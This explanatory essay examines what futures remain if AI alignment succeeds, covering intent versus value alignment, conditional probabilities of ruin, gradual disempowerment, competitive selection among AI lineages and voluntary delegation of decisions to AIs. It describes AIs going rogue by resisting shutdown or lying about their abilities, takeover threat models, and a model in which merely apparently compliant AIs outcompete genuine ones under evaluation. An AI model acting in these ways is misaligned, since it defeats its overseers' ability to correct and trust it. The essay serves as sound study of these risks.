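# If AI alignment succeeds: the futures that remain when humans decide

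## What does it mean to assume that AI alignment succeeds?

AI alignment is the problem of building AI that reliably pursues the goals people intend or, on a more demanding definition, goals that are good. Researchers began working on it because they feared that very capable systems with the wrong goals would take control of the world from humans, and most writing on the subject is about how likely this is and how to prevent it. A smaller literature starts from the assumption that alignment succeeds and AIs do not take control. Someone or something must still decide what the future will be like, and the assumption does not settle who that will be or whether they will choose well.

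Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the work people do. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith counts a system as superintelligent once it far outstrips human experts at every cognitive task where that is possible (it isn't in noughts and crosses, for example), even if much more powerful systems remain possible.

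An AI takeover occurs when AIs that act against their developers' intentions gain effectively all power. Carlsmith prefers the phrase "loss of control", because "takeover" suggests a single coordinated plot. Many AIs with different goals could each escape human control, continue to fight and trade with one another, and still leave humans with effectively no power. In Carlsmith's sense, an AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for instance by resisting shutdown or lying about what it can do. An AI general that obeys a dictator's order to invade a neighbouring country has therefore not gone rogue, and neither has an AI that tries to destroy the world because a doomsday cult built it to do so. If people voluntarily hand offices, companies and armies to AIs, that transfer is not a takeover either, though it would make a later one much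 easier.

Whether alignment will succeed is an open question, and one can assume that it does without predicting it. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reported that some researchers had become markedly more optimistic. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, had cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. But Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, said that researchers were still working "on easy mode", since their models were not yet really superhuman.

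### Two meanings of alignment

An AI has intent alignment if it reliably tries to do what its developers or users intend, whether or not those intentions are good. It has value alignment if it holds good values itself and acts on them, even when its users would not ask it to. A textbook by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, illustrates the range between the two with a request for coffee. The AI might fetch any coffee, make it the way the person likes it, suggest tea because coffee would be bad for the person's health, or act in the person's best interests whatever the command. CeSIA notes that researchers who say "alignment" most often mean intent alignment.

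The standard statement of that narrower idea comes from Paul Christiano, a former head of OpenAI's language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) wrote that an AI is aligned with an operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". This definition concerns what the AI is trying to do, so an aligned AI can still make mistakes. For example, it might buy apples because it believes its operator likes them, when the operator actually prefers oranges. An aligned AI can also make moral mistakes, and it can even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. This last possibility matters for the arithmetic below.

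"Alignment succeeds" therefore means something different for intent alignment and value alignment. With intent alignment, the people who direct the AI get a capable and loyal agent, and the quality of the result depends on what they want and how well they understand it. With value alignment, the result also depends on the AI's own character. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays on improving the long-run future, MacAskill (2025) compares this to preferring a president surrounded by people of moral character to one surrounded by yes-men. An AI of that kind could push back against a narrow or cruel request. The difficulty then is that somebody has to decide which values the AI will have.

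Value alignment also comes in degrees. Carlsmith uses "complete alignment" for AIs that fully share the values we would endorse after unlimited reflection. If success meant this, and such AIs ran the world, the future would be good by our own considered standards almost by definition, and the inquiry would be trivial. Carlsmith does not think that safety requires so much. An AI might stay safe because people limit its options, because it has something like a rule against lying, or because it accepts correction when people find a fault.

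Not everyone separates the two meanings so cleanly. Cotra (2023), in *"Aligned" shouldn't be a synonym for "good"*, argued that even perfect alignment only means that AIs will not deliberately disregard their designers' intent, which is not enough to make AI good for the world. A commenter on the announcement of Cotra's blog, *New blog planned obsolescence*, explained why some people treat "aligned" and "good" as synonyms. They believe that an AI powerful enough to automate science must grasp its makers' idea of goodness to avoid catastrophe, and that whoever built such an AI would already be most of the way to building a benevolent ruler. The disagreement is over whether a very powerful AI can be safe without being good. If it cannot, successful alignment would guarantee a fair amount about the future. Even then, being aligned could still differ from being good, because an AI can understand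 what is good and use that understanding to avoid disasters while its owners never ask it to do much good.

The question of what follows alignment arose in good part because the word's meaning narrowed in this way. Christiano recalled that he had earlier written of "the AI control problem", following Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and had used "the alignment problem" only for the task of building AIs that share human values. Solving alignment in that sense seemed to settle most of what people cared about. The word later came to mean that an AI tries to do what its operator wants, and Christiano said explicitly in 2018 that this leaves out the problem of working out which thing is right. By 2023 the argument that alignment is not enough was circulating in essays and conference papers, and some of its proponents also predicted that people with aligned AIs would mostly use them to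 raise their own consumption.

"Post-alignment problems" are the large problems that AI raises even if it does what its makers intend. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* gives as examples the welfare of AIs, the welfare of wild animals, and AIs that torture simulated people for game-theoretic reasons. Its author thinks that AI companies will almost certainly not solve such problems on their current course, though an aligned superintelligence might deal with them better than humans would. The welfare of AIs also bears on what it means for alignment to succeed. If AIs are moral patients, beings whose interests count in their own right, then the methods that keep them obedient may wrong them; Carlsmith, who works on those methods, writes of "cages and chains".

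### Solving, handling and avoiding the problem

People could escape an AI takeover without aligning anything, so it matters which escapes the assumption of success covers. Carlsmith sorts them by what people build and what they can do with it. People *solve* the alignment problem if they build superintelligent agents, keep control, and can safely draw out the agents' main beneficial abilities. They *handle* it if they build such agents and keep control but can use them only for a limited range of tasks, such as mathematical research, or under very tight restrictions. They *avoid* it if they never build superintelligent agents at all. People who handle or avoid the problem might still get much of the same benefit from narrower AIs or high-fidelity emulations of human brains. If they stay safe but forgo the benefits, Carlsmith calls the result "costly non-failure".

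Strictly, only solving the alignment problem counts as alignment success. A world that handles the problem may depend on confining AIs whose motives nobody trusts, and a world that avoids it has never tried its methods on a superintelligent agent. Neither world has had an AI takeover, so an argument that assumes only the absence of takeover covers both, though they may not stay free of one. In earlier notes for the essay, *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, Carlsmith observed that a world which avoids the problem must either prevent superintelligent agents from ever being built or eventually handle the problem or fail.

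Solving the alignment problem in Carlsmith's sense does not guarantee that humans stay in control. One developer can solve it while a rival's rogue AI is already loose, or while holding too little power to restrain more reckless competitors. A solution for one generation of AIs also does not automatically carry over to the next. Assuming that humans stay in control therefore means assuming both that somebody solves the problem and that no AI takeover happens despite the solution.

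Even together, the two do not specify how humans use superintelligence. Carlsmith requires only that some humans have *access* to the benefits. If they could cure cancer with superintelligent help but don't bother, they have still solved the alignment problem, and so has a totalitarian regime that uses its superintelligence mainly for bad ends.

### Conditioning on success

To assume that alignment succeeds is to condition on it, which means setting aside the worlds in which it fails and rescaling the remaining probabilities so that they again add up to 100 per cent. The simplest condition to work with is that no AI takeover occurs. The probabilities in this example are invented.

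| World | At the start | Takeover struck out | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs take over | 20% | – | – |
| War or a pandemic ends humanity | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| A few people rule | 16% | 16% | 20% |
| Many people and states share power | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Humans hand power to AIs | 8% | 8% | 10% |
| Nobody is in effect in charge | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| Total | 100% | 80% | 100% |

Striking out the first row leaves 80 per cent, and dividing each remaining figure by 0.8 brings the total back to 100. The proportions stay the same, so shared power is still two and a half times as likely as rule by a few. But every remaining world is now more probable, including the bad ones. The method is the same whether takeover began at 2 per cent or 90, so someone who thinks takeover very likely can still use it. Conditioning selects the worlds where takeover does not happen, without changing them. This differs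 from imagining that someone fixes the alignment of AIs in a world that was heading for disaster.

In 2023, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent, by which he meant a world governed by AIs after humans had failed to build ones that shared their values or cared much about helping them. He gave a 46 per cent chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. That figure is the sum of the 22 per cent for takeover, 9 per cent for most humans dying from other causes, such as a more destructive war or terrorism, and 15 per cent for other failures during a period of very fast technological change. His examples of these other failures were driving ourselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia and making unwise commitments.

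| Outcome | Christiano's estimate, 2023 | Given no AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | – |
| Most humans die from other causes | 9% | 12% |
| Humanity ruins its future in another way | 15% | 19% |
| None of these | 54% | 69% |

Christiano put the chance of a ruined future at 46 per cent. Takeover accounts for 22 points of this, and the other 24, more than half, are ruined futures without takeover. Worlds without takeover make up 78 per cent of the probability, so on these numbers the absence of takeover lowers the chance of ruin from 46 per cent to 24/78, or about 31 per cent, a reduction of about a third.

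Christiano did not state the 31 per cent figure himself. It is derived from his estimates and depends on some assumptions. The three causes of ruin must not overlap, and every takeover must count as ruin. His sum implies both, although he thought that a takeover need not be objectively terrible. The estimates must also cover the same period. The 46 per cent covers ten years and the takeover figure has no stated limit, but he said that almost all of the takeover risk fell within those ten years. He also treated the death of most humans as roughly equivalent to extinction, a shortcut he admitted was imprecise.

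The estimate also depends on what "alignment succeeds" rules out. Christiano's 22 per cent chance of AI takeover consists of 15 per cent for takeover by AIs that humans build and 7 per cent for a later takeover, after those AIs behave but build smarter successors. Someone who applies "alignment succeeds" only to the AIs that humans build would remove the 15 points and keep the 7. The chance of ruin is then 31/85, or about 36 per cent.

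These figures are rough. Christiano told readers to treat the percentages as having half a significant figure, and said that he might answer 50 per cent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after. If takeover stays at 22 per cent and the total chance of ruin varies between 33 and 66, the conditional figure ranges from 14 to 56 per cent. He also said that only the 15 per cent had much to do with his day job, and that people should defer to the other numbers even less. The numbers are what one well-informed person believed in 2023, before three years of rapid change in AI. A more durable point than the values themselves is that a person can expect much of the danger to come from something other than takeover, and for that person a large problem would remain even if alignment succeeded.

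### Survival and flourishing

Successful alignment does not guarantee survival, as Christiano's 9 per cent for deaths from other causes illustrates. Survival means that no catastrophe this century destroys nearly all future value, as extinction or a takeover by AIs with worthless goals would. Even with aligned AI, people could engineer a pandemic or fight a war with new weapons. An AI that faithfully serves a terrorist group is aligned with that group, and Carlsmith's doomsday cult could end humanity even if no AI disobeyed anyone. Aligned AI might also help people detect outbreaks and keep the peace, so its net effect on such risks is uncertain.

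Alignment could also fail without most humans dying or all value being lost. Christiano thought that most humans would die in only about half of AI takeovers (11 of the 22 percentage points he assigned to takeover). MacAskill imagines an AI that cares about humanity to some degree and takes over without violence, leaving people a flourishing sovereign society on Earth while it controls the resources beyond the solar system. If that AI's own civilisation went well by its own standards, a good deal of value would survive despite the failure of alignment.

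Survival is also a low bar. MacAskill uses *flourishing* to mean the expected value of the future given survival, as a share of the best feasible future's value. In an essay with Fin Moorhouse, he sets the best feasible future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, so there is only about a one in ten thousand chance of a better one. A near-best future has at least 90 per cent of the best feasible future's value, and a mostly-great future has at least half.

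Flourishing is an average, so a flourishing of 10 per cent could mean either that every future in which we survive is a tenth as good as it might be, or that one in ten reaches the best feasible level and the rest are worth nothing. Futures filled with suffering, worse than no future at all, lower the average further. A catastrophe short of extinction also counts as a loss of flourishing. A war that killed billions would leave humanity alive, but it might destroy existing democracies and, MacAskill expects, leave behind a culture less trusting and less open-minded than ours.

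Sceptics will ask by whose standard one future is better than another. MacAskill writes as though there were a correct moral view, but says that readers who doubt this can substitute the preferences they would have after an ideal process of reflection. On either reading, a future could be much better than the present and still fall far short of what is possible. MacAskill suspects that this is the usual case, and that a society like ours, without its obvious faults and with plenty of everything we now want, might achieve only a small part of what is possible. He guesses that flourishing is below 10 per cent.

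These measures do not correspond exactly to Christiano's. A future that he would class as irreversibly damaged might be worthless, which would count as a failure to survive in the sense above. It might instead keep a third of the best feasible value, which would count as survival with poor flourishing. His 31 per cent is therefore not an estimate of either measure.

### Who decides in the futures that remain

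Strike out AI takeover and extinction, and the futures that remain divide by who makes the decisions.

A few people may make the decisions. MacAskill points out that a company, a country or a group of countries could be the first to build superintelligence. He adds that the project's governing board would probably have the last word on what the AI obeys, and that the project might grow into something like a world government. In a human takeover, a person or small group uses obedient AI to gain effectively all power, and intent alignment makes this easier.

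Many people and states may decide what happens, through elections, markets, treaties and bargains, or through institutions that do not yet exist. The outcome then depends heavily on the procedure they use. Most democracies still have voters choose one candidate from a short list, which MacAskill thinks represents what voters want very poorly.

Humans may choose to let AIs make the decisions. They might appoint AIs to run firms and ministries because AIs do it better, or give AIs the vote because they think AIs deserve a say. Since digital beings can copy themselves quickly, MacAskill expects that AIs with votes would soon hold almost all the voting power. How good such a future would be depends heavily on whether the AIs are value-aligned or merely obedient.

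Even if alignment succeeds, there may in effect be nobody deciding. Carlsmith expects that people could soon find it hard to follow the choices AIs make for them, and would be tempted to defer on more and more of them. In gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture, even though every AI keeps doing what its user asked.

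## If AIs do not take over, do humans decide?

If AIs do not take over, it is natural to go straight on to ask which humans will be in charge. Written out in full, the reasoning behind that step is:

1. AI alignment succeeds, and AIs do not take over.
2. Humanity survives.
3. Unless AIs take over, surviving humans keep control of the world.
4. Whoever controls the world decides what its future will be like.
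5. Therefore, humans decide what the future will be like.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The first two are suppositions, but the other two are open to doubt. Humans could lose control without anyone taking it from them, either because they give it away or because the systems that run the world no longer depend on them. They could also own every company and hold every office and still get an outcome that none of them would have chosen, because each had to keep up with the rest.

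The word "decide" is ambiguous too. In a narrow sense, humans decide only as long as they keep making the important choices themselves. In a broad sense, they decide if events follow a course that some of them chose, whoever carries it out. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* uses the broad sense. Assadi counts humanity as choosing its future if a group of humans once settled what goals to give AIs and the AIs then ran everything by those goals. A compromise between powerful parties also counts, even if it fully satisfies none of them.

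### How humans could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues in detail against the premise that humans keep control. It points out that people steer large social systems partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but that these systems also serve people because they cannot run without human work and thought. AI that can do nearly all human work would remove that dependence, which is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

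Today's economy consists mostly of people producing things for other people. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US GDP, and labour's share has stayed at about 60 per cent for over a century. A café sells coffee because its customers have money, and most of them have money because they can do useful work. If AI did the work instead, wages would disappear, and businesses would have less reason to make what people want. Managers who disliked the trend would still have to follow it, because firms that kept slow human oversight would lose to firms that dropped it. People would also stop spending years on skills that a machine was about to acquire, so human ability would fall behind even before automation was complete.

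In a mild case, humans might be richer than they are now, because they own shares or receive state payments, but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In a severe case, AI-run businesses might outbid humans for land and energy until people struggled to afford necessities.

States need their citizens' taxes, labour and military service, which gives them a reason to treat citizens well. Governments funded by oil tend to be less accountable to their people, and a state that taxed AI profits instead of wages would be in a similar position. Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, or stand aside while others topple a government. Automated forces would remove that check, and AI surveillance could let a state stop protests before they began. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AIs which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing law meant, and reviewing the answers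 would take more AI.

The argument about culture is harder to state precisely. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as spreading from person to person. Harmful ones spread too, but those that ruin the communities holding them tend to disappear with them. If AIs write, recommend and consume cultural material, an idea could keep spreading whatever it did to people. Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Even other companies' models adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. The example is modest, since the harm was small and people did much of the spreading.

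Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and culture can damage one another as easily as they can correct one another. Companies enriched by AI can lobby for looser rules and pay for persuasion, as tobacco companies did for decades. Fixing a problem in one system can also move it to another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people depend on a state that no longer depends on them. If it regulates AI-made culture to protect its citizens, it gains power over how they see the world. Giving voters more direct power over the state leaves it more exposed to changes in the culture.

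All of this could happen with obedient AIs. The harm comes from the incentives of the whole system, and an AI that works for one company, ministry or person has no instructions about those incentives. Intent alignment might even speed up the process, because people more readily hand over work to machines they trust.

### Could owners and voters stop it?

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, defended its argument in an interview with Rob Wiblin for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Wiblin asked him to suppose that researchers make big breakthroughs in alignment around 2028 and that people can then trust AIs to follow the goals they set.

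Duvenaud accepts the economists' point that there is always more work to do and that humans might in principle be worth hiring at some wage, but he thinks the trouble of employing them could outweigh what they produce. He compares them to 12-year-olds, whom nobody wants to hire even for a dollar an hour. A hospital that let a human operate when a machine was safer would look reckless, so even a society that loved humans and wanted to empower them would consider it irresponsible to give them anything important to do. In politics, he thinks being needed has protected people more than voting has: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." People without jobs would have plenty of time to campaign, and a strong motive if state payments were their only income. He expects governments to find this unmanageable and clamp down. Wiblin was unsure that competition between countries would be fierce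 enough to force a leader to clamp down, given that the population would still have wealth and an interest in defending its rights.

People would also have superb advisers. An AI that truly served its user could warn them that they were losing influence and tell them how to vote or what to avoid. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope, but he notes that people can all see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate against it, as they may have done before the First World War. He also doubts that governments would let everyone have a fully loyal AI. Governments have good reason to stop AIs from helping people make bombs, and might then stop them from helping people organise protests, which would leave officials with obedient AIs and everyone else with restricted ones. He thinks people's influence over the state will most likely weaken slowly before something quicker happens, such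 as a coup. If humans staged the coup, a very small number of humans would still decide.

Property rights offer another defence, because if humans own all the AIs, the profits go to humans, who could become richer and more powerful than ever. Duvenaud counters that the English aristocracy held the land and the political connections before the Industrial Revolution and still mostly missed out on the new wealth. Losing capital would also be harder to recover from than it is today, because people could no longer earn it back by working. But he admits that he has no decisive story about how humans would lose everything, and finds it plausible that they would keep a small income indefinitely.

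Wiblin argued that the Earth holds a tiny part of the resources in space, so a machine economy would give up almost nothing by leaving much of the planet to humans. Duvenaud asked who would promise to do this and keep the promise. He said that a city with a single government can protect a forest for its monkeys, but without that government, whoever settles next to the forest has a reason to take a bit more of it. He concluded that stable good outcomes probably need strong global coordination, and that the outcome then depends on whether coordination improves before humans lose their influence.

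Some of these dangers are hard to reconcile with successful alignment. The aristocrats lost ground to other people, who had their own aims. An AI that does what its owner intends has no competing aims, and it would not campaign for the right to hold property unless somebody wanted it to. For humans to lose ownership, either some AIs must have independent goals or people must choose to favour AIs. People might well make that choice. When OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o on releasing GPT-5, so many users had become intensely attached to the older model that the company could not ignore the outcry.

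The cultural argument also depends on ownership. Tom Davidson, a researcher who wrote a response to the paper, pointed out that if humans still do most of the spending, their tastes will keep shaping the culture AIs produce. Duvenaud agreed that a market for human-friendly culture could last, but expected it to be small compared with what machines produce for one another. Property rights that courts and police actually enforce would therefore prevent much of the drift. They would do little for people who own nothing, and they would not guarantee that owners could use their wealth as they liked.

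### Competition

Owners may not be free to decide, because they have rivals. In what Assadi calls an "evolutionary future", competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The leading historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, and larger populations tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves, a change that nobody chose for humanity or could have stopped.

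Something similar might happen to digital minds. If employers keep copying the minds that work hardest and removing whatever adds nothing to output, the population's character changes without anyone deciding that it should. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Nick Bostrom, the minds lose consciousness because it doesn't help them compete economically. Allan Dafoe coined the term "value erosion" for the risk that competition permanently and drastically reduces how valuable the future could be. Assadi leaves open how good or bad an evolutionary future would be, but sees no reason to expect that whatever wins will also be best.

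Much of modern life seems to contradict this. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which Assadi considers a competitive disadvantage. But Assadi suspects that the freedom to make such choices is temporary. Most people now live far above subsistence, and technology changes too quickly for competition to eliminate disadvantageous practices. If growth and invention eventually slow down, the old competitive pressures could return.

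A world government could prevent an evolutionary future by banning practices that pay but that nobody wants. Strong coordination among many powers could do the same, and a large enough advantage of defence over attack would let a community ignore its rivals. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all of these are absent, its probability is at least:

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no defensive advantage, given neither)

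If each factor is 50 per cent, a figure chosen only for illustration, the minimum is 12.5 per cent. For equal factors to bring it below 1 per cent, each safeguard would need at least a 78 per cent chance of succeeding, given that the earlier ones had failed. Assadi also multiplies by the chance that humanity avoids extinction and uncontrolled AI in the meantime. Assuming that alignment and survival succeed removes this last factor, which makes an evolutionary future more likely, unless aligned AI also makes the safeguards more likely.

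AIs do not age, and they could preserve a society's values and undo any drift in their own goals. Rival powers might jointly build robots to enforce their treaties, but they would have to trust the code. Assadi recalls a 2015 contest in which programmers wrote software for inspecting nuclear weapons. The winning program's code looked legitimate, but it could pass off an object containing very little fissile material as a warhead. A world government would risk worldwide tyranny. Farming spread among people who had no means of reaching a global agreement. Its spread shows that competition can override what nearly everyone wants, but it is weak evidence of how often this would happen among parties who can negotiate.

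### A model of humans and AIs evolving together

The MIT financial economists Lo and Zhao (2026) built a mathematical model of this kind of competition in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, a draft dated 18 November. The basic unit is an AI instance, a fixed amount of computing power that runs one copy of an AI model. Instances from the same model family or training recipe form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, and 25 to 120 of these fit into a human generation. In each cycle an instance either provides a service to humans, which reduces its own replication, or puts everything into replication. Lo and Zhao call the helpful action "aligned" whatever the AI's goals, so the word is looser here than in "intent alignment".

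Now and then a shock, such as a failure in shared infrastructure, hits a whole lineage at once. Humans then restore some of the instances and try to favour the helpful ones. Helping humans therefore saves a lineage from near-extinction after a shock, though it slows the lineage's growth a little in ordinary times. Because growth compounds, a lineage that mixes helping with replicating can outgrow one that only replicates.

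If humans give no rewards in ordinary times, natural selection favours this share of helpful actions:

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a)/(2s − 1)

A result below 0 counts as 0, and one above 1 counts as 1. The chance of a shock in each AI generation is p, and c is the fraction of its resources that an instance uses to help. The accuracy of human help is s, meaning that humans restore a helpful instance with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s. The formula applies when s is above one half. The lineage's capacity to restore itself, as a fraction of the human capacity to restore it, is a. The table shows results for p = 2 per cent and c = 5 per cent.

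| Accuracy of human help (s) | AIs' own capacity relative to humans' (a) | Favoured share of helpful actions (f) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 40% |
| 90% | 0% | 28% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 20% | 3% |
| 90% | 25% | 0% |

Helpful behaviour disappears if humans are careless about which AIs they help, or if AIs can recover well enough without humans. Humans can also easily become careless, because judging AIs takes effort and people who do not bother still benefit when others do it well.

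Humans can keep the share up for a while by restricting the replication of AIs they judge unhelpful, but the penalty must be neither too light nor too heavy. In one worked case, genuinely compliant AIs win only if the penalty cuts a punished AI's replication by about 12 to 56 per cent. Above that range, AIs that merely appear compliant do better, because evaluators sometimes punish genuinely compliant ones by mistake.

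When these controls end, the share moves towards whatever level selection favours, however high the controls had pushed it. The speed varies widely. Suppose that humans stop distinguishing between helpful and unhelpful AIs, that helping reduces an AI's replication by 5 per cent, and that shocks are rare. Over 50 AI generations, or one human generation, the ratio of fully helpful AIs to those that only replicate falls to about 8 per cent of its starting value (0.95 to the power of 50). But in three simulated cases where humans kept favouring helpful AIs, the population typically took 12 to 45 human generations, or centuries at least, to approach its long-run level.

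Lo and Zhao present these thresholds as theoretical conditions and make no forecast, since most of the quantities are very hard to estimate. They also assume that control ends, and do not show that it must. Assuming that no AI takeover ever happens excludes the worst of this danger. But if we assume only that the first superintelligent AIs are aligned, the model gives a concrete reason to doubt that alignment will last.

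### Handing over on purpose

Humans might also stop deciding because they want to. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) think that the best outcome is one in which AIs make the main decisions. They reason that management, politics and military command are tasks like any other, so an economy in which humans still perform them is not fully automated, and slow human decisions hold back its growth. With full automation, output could eventually grow about as fast as computing power, which they say has historically grown by 20 to 30 per cent a year. For this to go well, the AI in charge must share humanity's long-run interests and be able to correct its understanding of them as it learns more.

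Growiec and Prettner count any transfer of decisions to AIs as a takeover, even a voluntary one, so their takeover probabilities include both voluntary and forced transfers. They made up several sets of probabilities for illustration, and two of these show how much the result depends on the chance of a transfer. Both sets assume that AI able to do all valuable work is certain to arrive. In the first, AIs take over decisions with a probability of 30 per cent. They have bad goals from the start in 30 per cent of those cases, and cannot correct themselves in half of the rest. Humans therefore keep deciding with a probability of 70 per cent, and AIs that turn out well decide with a probability of 10.5 per cent, so AIs decide in about 13 per cent of the worlds that avoid catastrophe. In the second set, the three figures are 80, 10 and 10 per cent, and AIs decide in about 76 per cent of the worlds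 that avoid catastrophe. Someone who believed something like the second set should expect that AIs will probably make the decisions if alignment succeeds.

Growiec and Prettner measure welfare by consumption, so slow growth looks like a large loss. Someone who cares more about where civilisation ends up than about how soon it gets there might accept slower growth to keep control for longer. But even Duvenaud expects a good outcome to eventually involve handing over most decisions to AIs, provided that humans would approve of how the AIs had been running things if the AIs ever asked them. Humans would then still decide in the broad sense, though no longer in the narrow one.

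### Does human control make sense beside a superintelligence?

If humans could not meaningfully direct a superintelligence, keeping control would not be a real alternative to handing it over. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer supposes that a superintelligence would obey and asks whether people could give it sensible instructions. He expects it to have options for which humans lack even the concepts. No human can give an example of such an option, so he imagines humans serving ants as an analogy.

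In one of Conitzer's stories, the humans do only jobs that ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters. They never develop science, so when a disease kills the colonies they don't know what to do. In a second story, they study the disease but may only pass on information, and they cannot explain infection to an ant. In a third, they may do anything that leaves the anthill unchanged, and they expand across the galaxy to protect ants that do not know what a planet is. In the last, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. Conitzer suspects that the council's answers would reflect its own views more than the ants'. Across these stories, the ants have little say unless the humans are limited so tightly that most of their abilities go to waste.

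One reply is that people can be in control without managing the details. A patient can decide whether to have an operation without knowing how to perform it, and a parliament can ban torture without listing every method. Humans could likewise tell a superintelligence what they want, rule some things out and leave the rest to it. Unlike ants dealing with humans, they could ask questions and reject any plan that nobody could explain to them.

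Conitzer grants that people could still contribute in some cases. AI might be only somewhat beyond the best human experts, so that people could follow its reasoning with a lot of effort and help. He doubts this, noting that people still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century of work on it. AI might also have no access to what human life feels like from the inside, and need people to supply that knowledge. He also allows that some people might settle for a future like the protected anthill's.

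The reply works well for choices that people already understand, such as whether to keep holding elections or how much of the Earth to leave wild. It works less well for a question like what to do with distant galaxies, where the best options may be ones that no human has thought of and familiar prohibitions may not clearly apply. A rule against inexplicable plans would keep humans in charge, but they would have to forgo whatever those plans offered. Human control is therefore coherent, but humans give up more to keep it as AI becomes more capable. Whether it is worth the sacrifice depends partly on moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. Conitzer suggests that if moral realism is true, a superintelligence is more likely than humans to discover what is right, and people might feel more comfortable leaving matters to it. If moral realism is false,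 there is no such truth to guide the AI in cases that human instructions don't cover.

### What the inference needs

If AIs do not take over, humans at least make the first decisions. Any later losses result from their own decisions to automate, compete or delegate. But humans decide how the future goes only if several other conditions also hold.

For humans to decide, later generations of AIs must also stay aligned, which may require people to keep rewarding good behaviour long after alignment first succeeds. Some people must have influence that does not depend on the value of their work, such as property that courts protect or votes whose results automated armies obey. Those people must be able to restrain competition among themselves, or be secure enough to ignore it. If they delegate decisions to AIs, they must understand their request well enough for the result to count as their choice,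 and the AIs must keep to that request.

Aligned AI could help meet all of these conditions if the people who direct it want that help. But the conditions don't require many people to take part, so a single ruler with a loyal automated army could satisfy them all.

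## What does success tell us about the world in which it happened?

Setting aside the worlds in which AIs take over also changes the mix of worlds left to consider. Some worlds have careful developers, capable governments and rivals who can make deals with one another, and others have none of these. If badly run worlds fail at alignment more often, more of them drop out, and the remaining worlds are better run on average. Assuming success therefore also means assuming something about how competent, coordinated or lucky the world was. How much we can learn from success, and even whether the news is good or bad, depends on exactly what we suppose and why alignment succeeded.

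### Surviving and being saved

In a supplement to *Better Futures*, MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell give an example in which the world is equally likely to be in either of two states. In the well-run state, flourishing is 19 per cent and the risk that the world does not survive is 2 per cent. In the badly run state, flourishing is 1 per cent and the risk is 38 per cent. Flourishing therefore averages 10 per cent, and the risk averages 20 per cent.

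Suppose we learn that a catastrophe would have happened but for our successful effort to prevent it. By Bayes' rule, the new probability that the world is badly run is the share of all such near-disasters that occur in badly run worlds:

P(badly run | we averted a catastrophe) = (0.5 × 0.38) / (0.5 × 0.38 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.19 / 0.20 = 95%

Expected flourishing is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19%, or 1.9 per cent, down from 10.

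Someone who learns only that the world survived should become more optimistic instead. MacAskill and Trammell do not make this second calculation, but it follows from their numbers:

P(well run | the world survived) = (0.5 × 0.98) / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.62) = 0.49 / 0.80 ≈ 61%

Expected flourishing rises to about 12 per cent. It is easier to see why the two results differ by counting 1,000 worlds.

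| Worlds | Well run | Badly run | Total | Average flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Heading for catastrophe | 10 | 190 | 200 | 1.9% |
| Safe without our effort | 490 | 310 | 800 | 12% |

The last two rows together cover every world, and the average across all worlds is 10 per cent. If the worlds heading for catastrophe are worse than average, the others must be better.

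The 12 per cent is the right starting point for estimating how good the future will be if alignment succeeds. Estimating how much good it does to prevent a catastrophe requires the 1.9 per cent, because prevention makes a difference only in worlds that were heading for one. MacAskill and Trammell conclude that, on these numbers, an extra percentage point in the chance of survival is worth about a fifth of what it first seemed. The average for the saved worlds is less than a sixth of the 12 per cent average for all surviving worlds.

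The 12 per cent also depends on nobody rescuing any of the 200 doomed worlds. If people rescue half of them, chosen at random, the survivors' average falls to 10.9 per cent. If they rescue all of them, it falls to 10 per cent, and we learn nothing from survival about how well run the world is.

### Which world gets saved

An effort to prevent nuclear war saves the world only if there would otherwise have been a war. If it does save the world, then the world is probably more prone to nuclear war than we thought, which is a bad sign for the future. This holds even if nobody finds out that the effort prevented a war. Trammell first raised this point in *Which World Gets Saved* (2018), and noted that neither MacAskill nor the philosopher Toby Ord had thought of it.

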